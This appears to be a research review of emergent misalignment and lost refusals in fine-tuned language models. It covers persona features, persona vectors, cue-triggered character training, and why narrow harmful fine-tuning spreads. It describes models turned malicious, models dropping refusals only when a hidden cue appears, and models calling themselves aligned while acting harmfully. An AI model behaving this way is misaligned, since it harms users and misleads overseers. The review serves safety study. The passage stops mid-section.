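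Some of the best support for the inference account comes from data with no harmful content. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. Training on slightly wrong mathematics answers led to misaligned replies to 4% of unrelated questions, and training on the most blatantly wrong ones raised this to over 60%. In all four subjects, misalignment was higher when the original model had assigned the training answers a lower probability. This fits the inference account, because someone who writes what they know to be false is probably dishonest, whereas an honest mistake suggests only ignorance. The paper attributes the effect to a conflict between what the model writes and what its activations represent as true, which is compatible with the persona explanation but doesn't require it.

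### Persona features in GPT-4o

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for these characters inside GPT-4o. They trained a sparse autoencoder to split the activations of the model's middle layer into 2.1 million features, then compared how active those features were before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. They picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most on 44 test questions and added each one to the original model's activations to see whether its answers became malicious.

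Ten features made the original GPT-4o misaligned when added and made the fine-tuned models behave better when subtracted. The strongest, which the researchers call the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text and to jailbreaks that tell a model to adopt a persona. Several others respond to sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately terrible advice.

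The toxic persona feature rose in every misaligned model examined, and this rise perfectly separated those models from the aligned ones. When only 5% of the training data was bad, the feature had already risen, even though the models still scored zero for misalignment.

Wang and colleagues also produced broad misalignment with reinforcement learning, by rewarding o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, for inaccurate answers. A reward is a single number, so the model had no malicious text to copy, which suggests that it could already play the character before this training. In its written reasoning, the trained model sometimes described itself as having a "bad boy" persona, while the original o3-mini often mentioned its role as ChatGPT.

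But the features produce different kinds of bad behavior rather than a single villainous character. Adding the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts without making it less accurate, whereas adding a sarcasm feature caused factual errors. Models fine-tuned on insecure code mentioned a desire for control more often, and gave users harmful advice less often, than models fine-tuned on bad advice.

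### What persona vectors add

A persona vector is a simpler way to represent a trait. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that researchers compute it the same way as the refusal direction, by comparing the model's average activations with and without the trait. An automated process can do this from a short description of the trait, without a sparse autoencoder or a search through millions of features.

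Chen and colleagues introduced the method in 2025. According to Villegas-Suarez and colleagues, Chen's team found that the further fine-tuning moved a model along a vector, the more strongly the model showed the trait. Chen's team proposed measuring training data along these vectors to spot dangerous datasets before training.

That kind of screening can miss important differences. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues wrote two datasets for each of 12 false facts. One only asserted the falsehood, and the other described a coherent world in which it was true. The plain assertions caused more misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts, yet both kinds of data scored about the same on all eight persona vectors tested. The scores indicated that the data was false but not how much training on it would change the model.

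The vectors may also become less reliable as a model's character changes. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* finds that the direction for a trait such as assertiveness depends on which persona the model has been told to play. A vector measured in the ordinary assistant could therefore work worst in the models whose character has changed most.

### Blocking a persona before it forms

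Wang and colleagues found their features by comparing models before and after misalignment, so the features might partly be products of the fine-tuning. Nadaf avoided this problem by extracting a persona subspace from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. The model wrote a reply, then processed it twice, once after a description of the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a description of the speaker as careful. Since the reply was identical both times, the difference in activations reflected who was supposed to be speaking.

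Nadaf did this for four topics, including code and extreme sports. Each topic gave a subspace of four directions in a space of 5,120 dimensions. The subspaces had an average overlap of 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with less than 0.001 for random subspaces. The shared persona subspace had an overlap of 0.18 with one built from differences in writing style, so style explained only a little of the similarity between topics.

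Nadaf then removed the persona subspace from the model's activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice. In a separate experiment, Nadaf added it to the untouched model. Another model judged the answers to 83 questions:

| Model | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned normally | 27.7% |
| Fine-tuned with a random subspace blocked | 27.5% |
| Fine-tuned with the persona subspace blocked | 0.0% |
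| Untouched, with the persona subspace added at five increasing strengths | 0.0%, 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8%, 45.4% |

Adding a random vector of the same size caused no misalignment. At even greater strengths of the persona subspace, many of the model's answers stopped making sense, so 45.4% is the highest meaningful rate.

Nadaf's subspace overlapped considerably with a direction like Anthropic's "Assistant Axis", which is linked to helpful, professional characters. The subspace might therefore just represent being a good assistant. But when Nadaf removed the overlap and blocked only the rest of the subspace, the rate was still 0.0%.

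Blocking the subspace was much less effective once the model was already misaligned, removing only about a third of its misaligned answers. The subspace therefore seems necessary for misalignment to develop in this model, but other activations may help to express it afterward. Preventing the weight updates from pointing along the subspace, while leaving the activations alone, had no effect (26.6% against 26.7%).

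Blocking the persona subspace also had a serious drawback, because it removed the narrow behavior the model had been fine-tuned to show. The rate of bad advice on the training topic fell from 90% to zero, whereas Nadaf had hoped it would fall by no more than five percentage points.

This could mean that bad advice on one topic depends on the same character as misalignment on every topic. But Nadaf used the same alignment ratings to measure the narrow and broad behaviors, so any change that made all the answers harmless would have reduced both to zero. The block might also have stopped the model from representing any bad character, and Nadaf didn't test whether the model could still write one into a story.

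Nadaf's test of spreading bad data over more topics provides weaker evidence. Training on four topics raised the probability of misaligned answers more than combining four separately trained models did, but the result reversed when the measure also accounted for well-behaved answers. Answers were judged misaligned 26.9% of the time after training on four topics and 15.4% of the time on average after training on one, a difference that could be due to chance.

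All of this evidence comes from a single model. Nadaf extracted the subspace after the model's ordinary post-training, so we can't tell whether it comes from pretraining.

### Where could the characters come from?

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tried to trace such features to the kind of text that might have produced them. They fine-tuned four open models of 7 to 27 billion parameters on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, which made 17% to 35% of the models' answers to general questions misaligned. They compared each model's features with those of a version trained on good advice on the same topic.

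Most of the features that changed had no obvious connection to safety. Among those that did, features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play rose, while features for refusal, empathy and the model's identity as an assistant fell. Adding a single jailbreak-persona feature to Gemma-3-27B produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, more often than any of the fine-tunes did. Only about a fifth of the hand-selected features produced misaligned answers at all, but random features almost never did.

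They then ran the models on one million web pages and looked for the pages that activated these features most. Many described villains, abuse or domination. Others were blog posts that had only a mocking tone in common. The models' developers haven't published their pretraining data, so the pages show what kind of text the features respond to, but not which documents the features were learned from.

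Fine-tuning on these human-written pages didn't make the models coherently misaligned. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a Gemma model that gave incoherent answers about a third of the time. When the same Gemma model was fine-tuned on questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote using those pages as inspiration, the rate reached 10.4% and most answers still made sense. Question-and-answer pairs inspired by random pages produced a rate of only 4.0% under the same conditions, so the subject matter contributed as well as the format.

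Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning attaches an existing character to the assistant's role. A villainous reply to a user's question suggests that the assistant is a villain, whereas a web page about a villain shows only that villains exist. This fits the inference account well. However, the question-and-answer pairs differed from the web pages in both their format and their machine-written wording, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

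### The case against a change of character

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue for a more ordinary explanation, that models behave worst on prompts that resemble their training data. They collected 822 questions from real chatbot conversations and, before any harmful fine-tuning, measured how far the model's activations on each question were from its average activations on the training prompts. After fine-tuning, another model rated how evil each answer was, from 0 to 100.

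The trained models tended to give more evil answers to questions that were closer to their training data. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and evil was −0.73, where −1 would mean that evil decreased with every increase in distance. The original models showed almost no correlation (−0.07).

These correlations probably overstate how well distance predicts any one answer. Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 questions, which smooths out much of the variation, and reported the layer with the best correlation for each model. But the pattern appeared at many layers, so choosing the best layer doesn't explain it.

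Format also had a large effect. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as computer code, turned insecure code into advice, and reformatted a dataset of odd aesthetic preferences. Advice had more effect than code with the same content, and changing the format cut the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average. If the model inferred a character purely from what the answers mean, their format shouldn't matter this much. A defender of the persona explanation could reply that a reckless adviser is easier to recognize in conversation than in code, but nobody seems to have predicted the effect of format.

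Li and colleagues also challenged earlier reports that misaligned models converge on a common direction. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions from models trained on medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but the medical and insecure-code directions were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the medical model's own direction cut its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction raised them to 15.3%.

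This only partly conflicts with Nadaf's results. Nadaf found that three finished models had changed in nearly the same direction, but all three had learned from advice, where Li and colleagues also found strong similarity. The disagreement is over code, which shared Nadaf's persona subspace. But Nadaf obtained that subspace by describing the speaker to the model, and Li and colleagues argue that a described character is a poor guide to what fine-tuning does.

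### Does fine-tuning act like a prompted persona?

Li and colleagues tested this by comparing four models fine-tuned on insecure code with the same models told to be evil or shown eight evil answers first. If fine-tuning simply switched the model to an evil character, how evil the models acted should have depended on distance from the insecure-code data in a similar way under all three methods. The table gives the rank correlations between that distance and how evil the models acted.

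| Model | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Told to be evil | Shown eight evil answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.86 | −0.08 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | −0.64 | −0.28 | −0.01 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | −0.65 | −0.66 | 0.77 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.84 | 0.69 | 0.72 |

The prompted models mostly lacked the strong negative correlation that fine-tuning produced. Olmo was a clear exception, since telling it to be evil gave the same pattern as fine-tuning.

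The comparison is good evidence against a complete switch to an evil character, but weaker evidence against a character that the model plays only in some contexts. An instruction to be evil applies equally to every question, whereas fine-tuning might teach the model to be evil in conversations like those it trained on, and less so as conversations become less similar. That would produce the gradient that Li and colleagues found. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues describe earlier work in which models seemed aligned on general questions but still misbehaved on prompts that resembled their training data.

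Weckauff and colleagues provide different evidence against a single evil persona. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on six kinds of harmful data and asked each model whether it was more like an aligned AI or a misaligned one. The models trained on bad financial, medical and sports advice picked the misaligned description at least 96% of the time. Those trained on insecure code, security advice and legal advice picked the aligned one every time. But when asked each test question ten times, they gave at least one harmful answer to 65% of the questions for the insecure code model, 97% for the security advice model and 92% for the legal advice model.

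Weckauff and colleagues conclude that different data produces different personas. Their early activation analysis suggests that harmful behavior and self-description are encoded separately, so training could change one without the other. But a deceitful character would also claim to be aligned, so a model's description of itself is weak evidence of which character it is playing.

No one seems to have published a rebuttal of Li and colleagues' test. Costa and Vicente acknowledge that it challenges the idea of a general switch to an evil persona. They propose that the model gets worse at keeping characters apart, which they call persona-model collapse. They had models answer a 30-item questionnaire about moral values while playing 100 characters, ten times each. GPT-4o chose one of the two ends of the rating scale in 19% of its answers before fine-tuning and in 73% after fine-tuning on insecure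 code.

Training on secure code also raised that figure, to 48%, so much of the change comes from fine-tuning of any kind. The stronger evidence is that most insecure-code models, when they weren't playing a character, gave high ratings to nearly every moral value, including care and fairness. The original models rated care and fairness low when playing toxic characters, so the insecure-code models didn't answer like any of the toxic characters tested. Costa and Vicente point out that collapse and a change of character could still happen together.

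### Does a change of character explain lost refusals?

Nearly all of these experiments scored malicious answers to harmless questions, and GPT-4o kept refusing harmful requests even after insecure-code training had made it malicious. This is surprising if the model was playing a villain, since a villain would presumably help with harmful requests.

Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, measured both character and refusal. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B on replies to everyday questions about health, careers and cars. The replies were written in one of three characters: evil, sycophantic (flattering and eager to agree) or hallucinating (confidently making things up). They then sent the models 100 harmful requests framed to suit each character, and counted a request as successful only if the reply gave usable help.

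The original models fulfilled at most 1% of these requests. After training, the rates were 76% and 81% for the evil character, 72% and 81% for the hallucinating one, and 56% and 45% for the sycophantic one. Training on a character can therefore weaken refusal even when the training questions are harmless.

Su and colleagues also trained models to adopt a character only when a cue appeared in the prompt. Without the cue, these models still refused 92% to 97% of harmful requests. When the cue was present and the request suited the character, they fulfilled 44% to 95%. Half of the training examples had no cue and showed ordinary good behavior, which makes the high refusal rates less surprising. But the experiment shows that a model can keep its refusals in one context and lose them in another, which would fit a character that appears only some of the time.

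Activations along the evil persona vector rose when these attacks succeeded and stayed near normal when plain harmful requests failed. Su and colleagues acknowledge that this is only a correlation. Their results are also hard to apply to the one-prompt experiment, because the models there fulfilled plain requests that nobody had adapted to a character.

In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on sycophantic or hallucinating replies and measured attack success on plain harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set. They also tried adding the matching persona vector during training and removing it afterwards. The idea is that if the vector already supplies the trait, training will build less of it into the weights.

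| Model | Sycophancy data | Hallucination data | Hallucination data, with vector added during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8% | 61% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20% | 72% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48% | 91% | 6% |

Training a model to make things up weakened refusal far more than training it to please the user. A simple persona explanation would predict the opposite, because a character eager to please should be the one that stops refusing. Tang and colleagues don't report attack success for the original models, so we can't say exactly how much refusal either kind of data removed.

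A shared refusal signal might explain this better. A model that invents an answer to every question has learned not to say "I don't know", and Son and colleagues found that refusals due to lack of knowledge have a lot in common with safety refusals. Training against one could weaken the other without any change of character. This is a guess that one could test by training a model to make things up while still admitting ignorance on some questions.

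Adding the hallucination vector preserved refusal much better than it prevented hallucination. All three models still scored at least 70% on the hallucination trait, although their attack success fell by 39 to 85 percentage points. The vector evidently affects something that refusal depends on, but this need not be a character. Tang and colleagues ran each condition once and did not compare the vector with a random one. Refusal improved less on unsafe prompts from XSTest, where the two Qwen models still complied with roughly 25% to 43% of the prompts. For sycophancy, adding the vector made little difference, and the direction of the change varied between safety tests.

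Refusal training may affect how easily a model takes on a malicious character. When Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward inaccurate answers, versions of o3-mini trained without safety data became substantially more misaligned than the standard versions. They saw no such difference with supervised fine-tuning. The one-prompt experiment also used reinforcement learning, so a model that loses its refusals this way might be easier to make malicious later, though nobody has tested this.

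An obedient persona is probably the most relevant to refusal, and Qi and colleagues' identity-changing examples come closest to training it directly, although the obedient identity stayed in the prompt during testing. A better test would apply Nadaf's method to the fake-news experiment by extracting a subspace for an obedient character from the original model, blocking it during training, and checking whether the trained model still refuses requests for malware and fraud. If it refused them but had learned to write the fake news article, the persona explanation would have much stronger support. If it stopped refusing anyway, a change to that character couldn't be the cause.

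## Why does training change behavior broadly when a narrow change would fit the data?

A model trained to comply with requests for fake news could learn to comply with only those requests, just as a correction for category A alone fitted the data in the toy example. A shared refusal signal or a ready-made character makes a broader change possible, but neither explains why training produces the broader change rather than the narrow one.

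A training method's inductive bias is its tendency to reach some solutions over others that also fit the data. According to the inductive-bias account, models lose refusal broadly because training reaches a broad change more easily than a narrow one.

### The missing topic detector

To comply only with requests for fake news, a model needs the same change that would make it always comply, plus a detector that recognizes those requests and cancels the change for all others. If every training example is about fake news, a model without the detector fits the data just as well, so nothing in the data favors adding the detector.

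Training can even favor a model with no detector over one with an imperfect detector. The loss on a token is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token. Suppose one model always complies and gives the correct opening token a probability of 90% on every example. Its average loss is −ln(0.9) ≈ 0.11. Another model has a detector that recognizes the topic in 95% of examples. It gives the correct token a probability of 95% in those, but only 1% in the rest, where it still tries to refuse. Its average loss is 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 4.6 ≈ 0.28. The second model does better on most examples, but its loss on the few it misses is so high that its average loss is more than twice that of the first.

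However, language models recognize topics very well, and a detector could avoid most misses by answering "yes" when unsure. A model that treated every vaguely medical question as medical would lose little, and it still wouldn't give malicious answers about politics. The high loss from misses is therefore probably only part of the explanation. Timing may matter more, because a change that applies everywhere lowers the loss from the first training step, while a detector helps only once it works fairly well.

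The account also assumes that the model can already do what it refuses to do. The change might have spread less in the image generator because that model couldn't already do some of those things.

### Forcing a model to learn only the narrow task

The best evidence for this account comes from research on emergent misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) tried to train a model to give bad medical advice but otherwise behave normally. Ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice made the model misaligned on general questions too, and most attempts to prevent this also stopped it from learning to give the bad medical advice.

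| Training data | Bad advice on medical questions | Misaligned answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice only | about 60% | about 40% |
| Bad medical advice, diluted 1:12 with good advice on other topics | under 5% | 0% |
| Bad medical advice, plus a penalty for changing on other topics | up to 65% | 0% |

When one-sixth of the mixed data was bad advice, the model still became broadly misaligned. With a smaller share, it learned neither the narrow behavior nor the broad one very well.

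A KL penalty on other topics, such as finance, finally got the model to tell the topics apart. Unlike the penalty in the one-prompt refusal experiment, this one raised the loss when the model lacked a topic detector.

So a narrow solution exists, but ordinary training doesn't produce it. To learn why, the researchers compared narrow and general solutions in three kinds of fine-tune. One added a single direction to the model's activations, and the other two used LoRA adapters of different sizes.

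They measured efficiency as the loss a solution achieves for a given size of change. The size, or norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared weight changes, so changing one weight by 3 and another by 4 gives a norm of 5. They scaled each solution up and down and recorded its loss on the bad medical advice. The general solution, which makes the model broadly misaligned, reached a lower loss than the narrow one, meaning it predicted the bad advice better, and it usually needed a smaller change to do so.

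To measure stability, they replaced part of each learned change with random noise:

new change = √(1 − ε²) × (learned change) + ε × (noise)

At ε = 0.6, for example, the learned change keeps 80% of its strength. At every noise level, the loss rose more for the narrow solution than for the general one.

Finally, they took models that had already learned the narrow task, removed the KL penalty, and continued training them on bad medical advice. The models drifted back to the general solution and became broadly misaligned.

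This last result is the most convincing, because once the penalty was removed, the models lost their good behavior on other topics even though nothing in the data discouraged it. The comparison of losses is slightly unfair, since the narrow models had trained under the penalty and we would expect that to make them do somewhat worse on the medical data.

A model can also appear to have learned a narrow change when it has learned a broad one. Some models trained with a weaker KL penalty gave no misaligned answers to general questions until the researchers scaled up the learned change. The penalty had suppressed the general solution without replacing it with a narrow one.

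Soligo and colleagues also found that the general solution has more influence on the model's predictions for pretraining text. Pretraining may therefore leave a model with a broad concept of bad behavior that a small change can activate, whereas the model would have to learn a concept of behaving badly only about medicine. This is compatible with the persona explanation, because the broad change could be a change of character. It doesn't explain why pretraining produces such a broad concept.

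We should be a little wary of this account because it came after the fact. Experts in a survey registered before the results were known failed to predict emergent misalignment. The account also has an exception. Training repeatedly on only a handful of different examples sometimes changed behavior only narrowly, perhaps because the model had memorized the answers. The one-prompt refusal experiment used even less variety but changed behavior broadly, possibly because a model in reinforcement learning keeps writing new replies to the same prompt and so has no fixed answer to memorize.

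### Does a different path through training help?

Training could miss the narrow solution because of the path the weight updates take. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tested this by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with different learning schedules, which set how large the weight updates are at each point in training. Some schedules periodically make the updates larger again, which can move a model from one solution to another.

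*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* covers 29 schedules and looks for pairs of runs in which one run had both a lower training loss and clearly better behavior on general questions than the other. It found no convincing case. On a set of 24 questions, some runs appeared better by 16 or 17 points out of 100. On sets of 200 or more questions, the largest gap was only about 4 points, so most of the apparent advantage came from the small number of questions. In general, the better a run had learned the financial advice, the worse it behaved elsewhere.

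The test used only one model and one dataset. The schedules also changed only the path the model took through training, and gave it no information about how to behave on other topics. The inductive-bias account predicts that all 29 schedules would fail, as they did, but their failure doesn't show that a narrow solution was unreachable. Penalizing changes in behavior on other topics might have produced one.

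The order in which models learn is harder to explain. If the broad change is the easiest one to learn, it should appear as the model learns the narrow task, not afterward. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models during training on insecure code. In the seven runs where an open model became broadly misaligned, the last copy that still behaved normally had already learned an average of 93% of the narrow task.

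At least two explanations would reconcile this with the account. The models may first learn a fairly narrow solution and then move to the general one as they reduce the remaining loss, as the narrow medical models did once the penalty was removed. Or the broad change may begin early but be too small to detect, since the researchers counted a model as misaligned only when the difference was statistically significant. Insecure code may also be a special case because it looks so different from conversation. The narrow task and the broad misalignment were harder to separate with medical advice.

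### What happens when the data do penalize a missing detector?

Models may change broadly because nothing in the data rewards them for detecting the narrow case. If so, adding contrasting examples should make them learn to detect it. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. A model that poisoned all its recipes would fit this data badly, so it had to learn to distinguish fish dishes from the others.

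With 20% of the recipes poisoned, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the usual general questions. But when the researchers gave three of those questions a maritime theme, such as being bored on a fishing trip, it gave misaligned answers 1.4% to 8.7% of the time. The model had learned to detect maritime themes in general, and its bad behavior extended well beyond recipes. The contrasting examples narrowed the change only along the dimension on which they differed from the poisoned ones.

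A small share of ordinary examples can be enough to keep misaligned behavior mostly confined to prompts that resemble the narrow training data. Dubiński's team trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to general questions less than 0.4% of the time. The rate was 25% when a system prompt asked it to format its answers like code.

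This seems to conflict with the medical experiment, in which a model became broadly misaligned even though five-sixths of its data was good advice. The two experiments used different models, and GPT-4o may be better at learning such distinctions. The data also differed, since code is easy to tell from conversation, while bad medical advice and good financial advice look much alike apart from the subject.

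Refusal seems to respond to contrast too, since Su and colleagues' models kept refusing when the cue for their bad character was absent.

A training context can also supply a detector without any contrasting examples, if the model already treats that context as unusual. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, trained 120 versions of Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B to show one of four behaviors, such as flattering the user or mentioning goblins, under one of 15 system prompts. They then tested each version under other prompts and calculated:

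narrowness = (rate under the training prompt) − (average rate under other prompts)

Narrowness is how much more often a model shows a behavior under the training prompt than under other prompts. A model that mentioned goblins in 90% of its replies under the training prompt and 20% under others would have a narrowness of 70 points. Behaviors stayed narrower when the training prompt had moved the model's activations further from their usual state before any fine-tuning (the average correlation was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama). "You are a helpful assistant" hardly changes the activations, so behavior learned under it spread widely. An instruction to play an odd character changes them more, so training can link the behavior to that change.

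The researchers also traced which tokens' activations the learned behavior depended on. In models with narrow behavior, it depended more on the tokens of the system prompt, while in models with broad behavior, it depended more on the tokens that mark the start of every reply. This is roughly what we would expect if narrow models use the context to detect when the behavior applies and broad models don't.

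A preliminary experiment in the same paper measured refusal, which was not one of the four behaviors. Qwen3-4B, trained without a system prompt to accept harmful requests, went from accepting none to accepting all of them. With a system prompt that told it to refuse harmful requests, it still accepted 26%, compared with 0% for the original model. Most fine-tuning for refusal uses ordinary prompts like those in this training, which are close to the model's usual state, and that may be one reason the effects spread so far.

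### Which harm categories does the change reach?

The account so far predicts broad change, but not which harm categories should change most. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) measured this for refusal in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*. They trained Mistral-7B and Qwen-7B to stop refusing requests on one topic, either cybersecurity or "safety", by making the models' own refusals on that topic less probable. The training included no harmful answers. The table gives Mistral's refusal rates on seven topics.

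| Topic | Original model | Trained on cybersecurity | Trained on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 67% | 6% | 10% |
| Safety | 94% | 64% | 37% |
| Bias | 96.5% | 94.5% | 39.5% |
| Toxicity | 100% | 99% | 96.5% |
| Medical and legal advice | 46% | 40% | 17% |
| Privacy | 28% | 28% | 9.5% |
| Sensitive content | 23% | 24% | 17% |

Training on cybersecurity mostly affected cybersecurity refusals. Safety refusals fell by about a third, but refusals on the other topics barely changed. Training on safety reduced refusals on other topics far more, and cybersecurity refusals ended up lower than safety refusals. Toxicity refusals hardly changed in either run.

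Training on cybersecurity had an even narrower effect in Qwen, reducing cybersecurity refusals from 93% to 10% but safety refusals only from 98% to 91%. Training on safety again had broad effects, reducing cybersecurity refusals to 13% and bias refusals from 100% to 62%. However, the researchers had to retrain all of Qwen's weights for the safety run, rather than just a LoRA add-on, which could have made the effects broader. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmful answers produced similar patterns in both models, so the unevenness isn't specific to training against refusals.

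Mushtaq and colleagues think the loss of refusal spreads between topics whose internal representations overlap. They took the original Mistral model's activations at an early layer on 200 prompts per topic, computed the main direction for cybersecurity and for safety, and compared each direction with the activations for the other topics. The cybersecurity direction was most similar to the activations for safety prompts, and the safety direction overlapped with all the topics, which matches how the loss of refusal spread.

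This is suggestive, but it rests on only two trained topics and one layer. The "safety" topic may also mix many kinds of harm, because the researchers collected its prompts from general safety benchmarks and had GPT-3.5 sort them by topic. A mixed training set would overlap with every topic and weaken refusal on all of them, even if overlap between concepts had no effect of its own. Training on each of the seven topics in turn would give 42 pairs of trained and untrained topics to compare, instead of 12.

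In a study of emergent misalignment, Zhang and colleagues measured how much of each test prompt's activations lay along the main directions of the training prompts' activations before fine-tuning. At a middle layer of two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models, this overlap explained 84% of the variation in how closely the later shift in a test prompt's activations matched the shift in the training prompts' activations. At the last layer, it explained 26%. Overlap with random directions explained only 3% to 4%. Li and colleagues' finding that misaligned answers become rarer with distance from the training data also fits this pattern.

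Reinforcement learning can spread harmful compliance much more evenly across categories. *Behind Harmful Compliance* (Kabir and Tiganj, 2026) reports that two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, scored about 4.6 out of 5 for harmful compliance across all the categories tested after reinforcement learning on only one. The main exception was when that one category was privacy.

These results may differ from Mushtaq's for several reasons. Rewarding a model for harmful compliance may teach it a more general lesson than making particular refusals less likely. The training may also have been stronger. Once a model complies with nearly every request, all categories show similar compliance, even if the model began complying in some much earlier than in others. Mushtaq's team chose versions of their models that had lost little general ability, which probably left more of the differences between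 categories visible.

### Does the subject matter, or the kind of task?

A request has a subject, such as medicine or malware, and a task, such as giving advice or summarizing a text. Researchers usually describe narrow training by its subject. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* by crossing three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarization). They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B on harmful answers for one combination at a time, then tested the models on all 12 combinations and counted answers that were misaligned but still made sense.

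Misalignment spread more easily to new subjects than to new tasks. For example, a model trained on bad medical tutoring would also tend to be a bad tutor in finance and sports, but would give harmful summaries less often. Training on either advice or tutoring strongly affected the other, perhaps because both involve telling the user what to do.

The task also affected how much misalignment the training caused overall. Averaged over all 12 combinations, OLMo-3-7B gave misaligned answers 63% of the time after training on tutoring and 24% after training on summarization. When the researchers grouped the same models by subject, the averages ranged only from 45.5% for sports to 47.9% for finance.

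Part of this may be because some prompts leave more room for harmful answers than others. A question about a risky investment can easily be answered with harmful advice, but a summary of a mathematics passage is hard to make harmful without making it nonsense. Another model's ratings of how much room each prompt left predicted which prompts received misaligned answers.

To avoid this problem, Askin and colleagues trained a small model from scratch on artificial sequences. Each subject had its own rules for which items could follow which. Each task was a rule for choosing an answer and had two valid answers, such as the last item or the first, one of which the researchers simply labeled "misaligned". They taught the model to give the aligned answers, then fine-tuned it to give the misaligned answer for one task in one subject.

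On the trained task, the rate of misaligned answers rose by 84 to 93 percentage points in all five subjects, including one that had almost nothing in common with the training subject. On the other tasks, it rose by about 0 to 78 points, with larger increases for tasks with similar rules. The model's training data included nothing about villains or reckless doctors, so behavior can spread across subjects without any change of character. This probably happens because the model uses the same internal computation for a task whatever the subject, and fine-tuning changes that computation. Misalignment also spread furthest from the tasks the model had learned best, which would make sense if well-learned tasks rely more on shared computation.

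These experiments didn't measure refusal, but they suggest another explanation for the refusal results. Benchmarks such as SORRY-Bench sort harmful requests mainly by subject, but many of the requests share a task, such as writing instructions or a persuasive text. Training on a fake news article could therefore reduce refusal across 44 categories partly because the model learns to comply with writing requests on any subject. If so, training should reduce refusal less for unfamiliar tasks than for unfamiliar subjects. Crossing harm categories with tasks in the same way could test this.

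### Can a single switch explain an uneven spread?

A single switch, such as the shared refusal score in the toy example, can affect some categories more than others. As training lowers the score, requests just above the threshold will fall below it first, while those far above it may still be refused.

But a single switch does not easily explain Mushtaq's cybersecurity run, which ended nearly all of Mistral's cybersecurity refusals but left its privacy refusal rate unchanged at an already low 28%. If one switch controlled both, the privacy requests that the model still refused would all have to score well above the threshold, while most cybersecurity requests scored just above it. That is possible, but it would be quite a coincidence for the same pattern to occur in Qwen, where the privacy rate stayed at 32%.

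A single switch can't easily explain another difference between the two Mistral runs. Training on safety reduced refusals on all six other topics more than training on cybersecurity did, so if one switch controlled refusals, safety training must have turned it down further. Cybersecurity refusals should then have been at least as low after safety training, but they were 10%, compared with 6% after cybersecurity training. The same pattern appears in Qwen (13% against 10%) and in Mistral after ordinary fine-tuning on harmful answers (17% against 7.5%), but not in Qwen after ordinary fine-tuning (5% against 13%). These gaps are small enough that chance could explain some of them.

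A shared core of refusal with parts specific to each category of harm fits better. Training on cybersecurity could mostly change the cybersecurity part, while training on a mixture of harms, or rewarding harmful compliance in general, would change the core. Some of what the categories share may also be in how models produce harmful content rather than in how they refuse. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* found that removing the weights most involved in one type of harmful answer substantially reduced the other types.

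On this view, the inductive bias toward broad change varies in strength. Training makes whichever change lowers the loss most easily. Which change that is depends on how much of the refusal mechanism the topic shares with other topics, whether the model can already distinguish the topic from them, and whether doing so would lower the loss on the training data.

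## Is safety behavior unusually easy to disturb?

Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusal, as Qi, Zeng and colleagues found with the everyday instructions in Alpaca. Nothing in that data rewarded the model for helping with a crime. Perhaps almost any change to the weights disturbs refusal. If so, training on a fake-news prompt might weaken refusals of malware requests for much the same reason that training on cooking questions would.

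### Low points and steep directions

Researchers usually describe this delicacy using the image of a landscape. Suppose a model had only two weights. Every pair of values would be a point on a map, and the height at that point would be the model's error on some task. Training moves the weights downhill until they reach a low point. Curvature is how steeply the ground rises from there, and it can differ by direction. In a long, narrow valley, a few steps sideways raise the error sharply, while many steps along the floor change it very little.

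Each task has its own loss function over the same weights. A model may have a low loss on refusing harmful requests when a developer starts to fine-tune it on something else. Fine-tuning then changes the weights to reduce the loss on the new task, whether or not this increases the loss on refusal.

Close to the low point, a standard approximation gives the damage:

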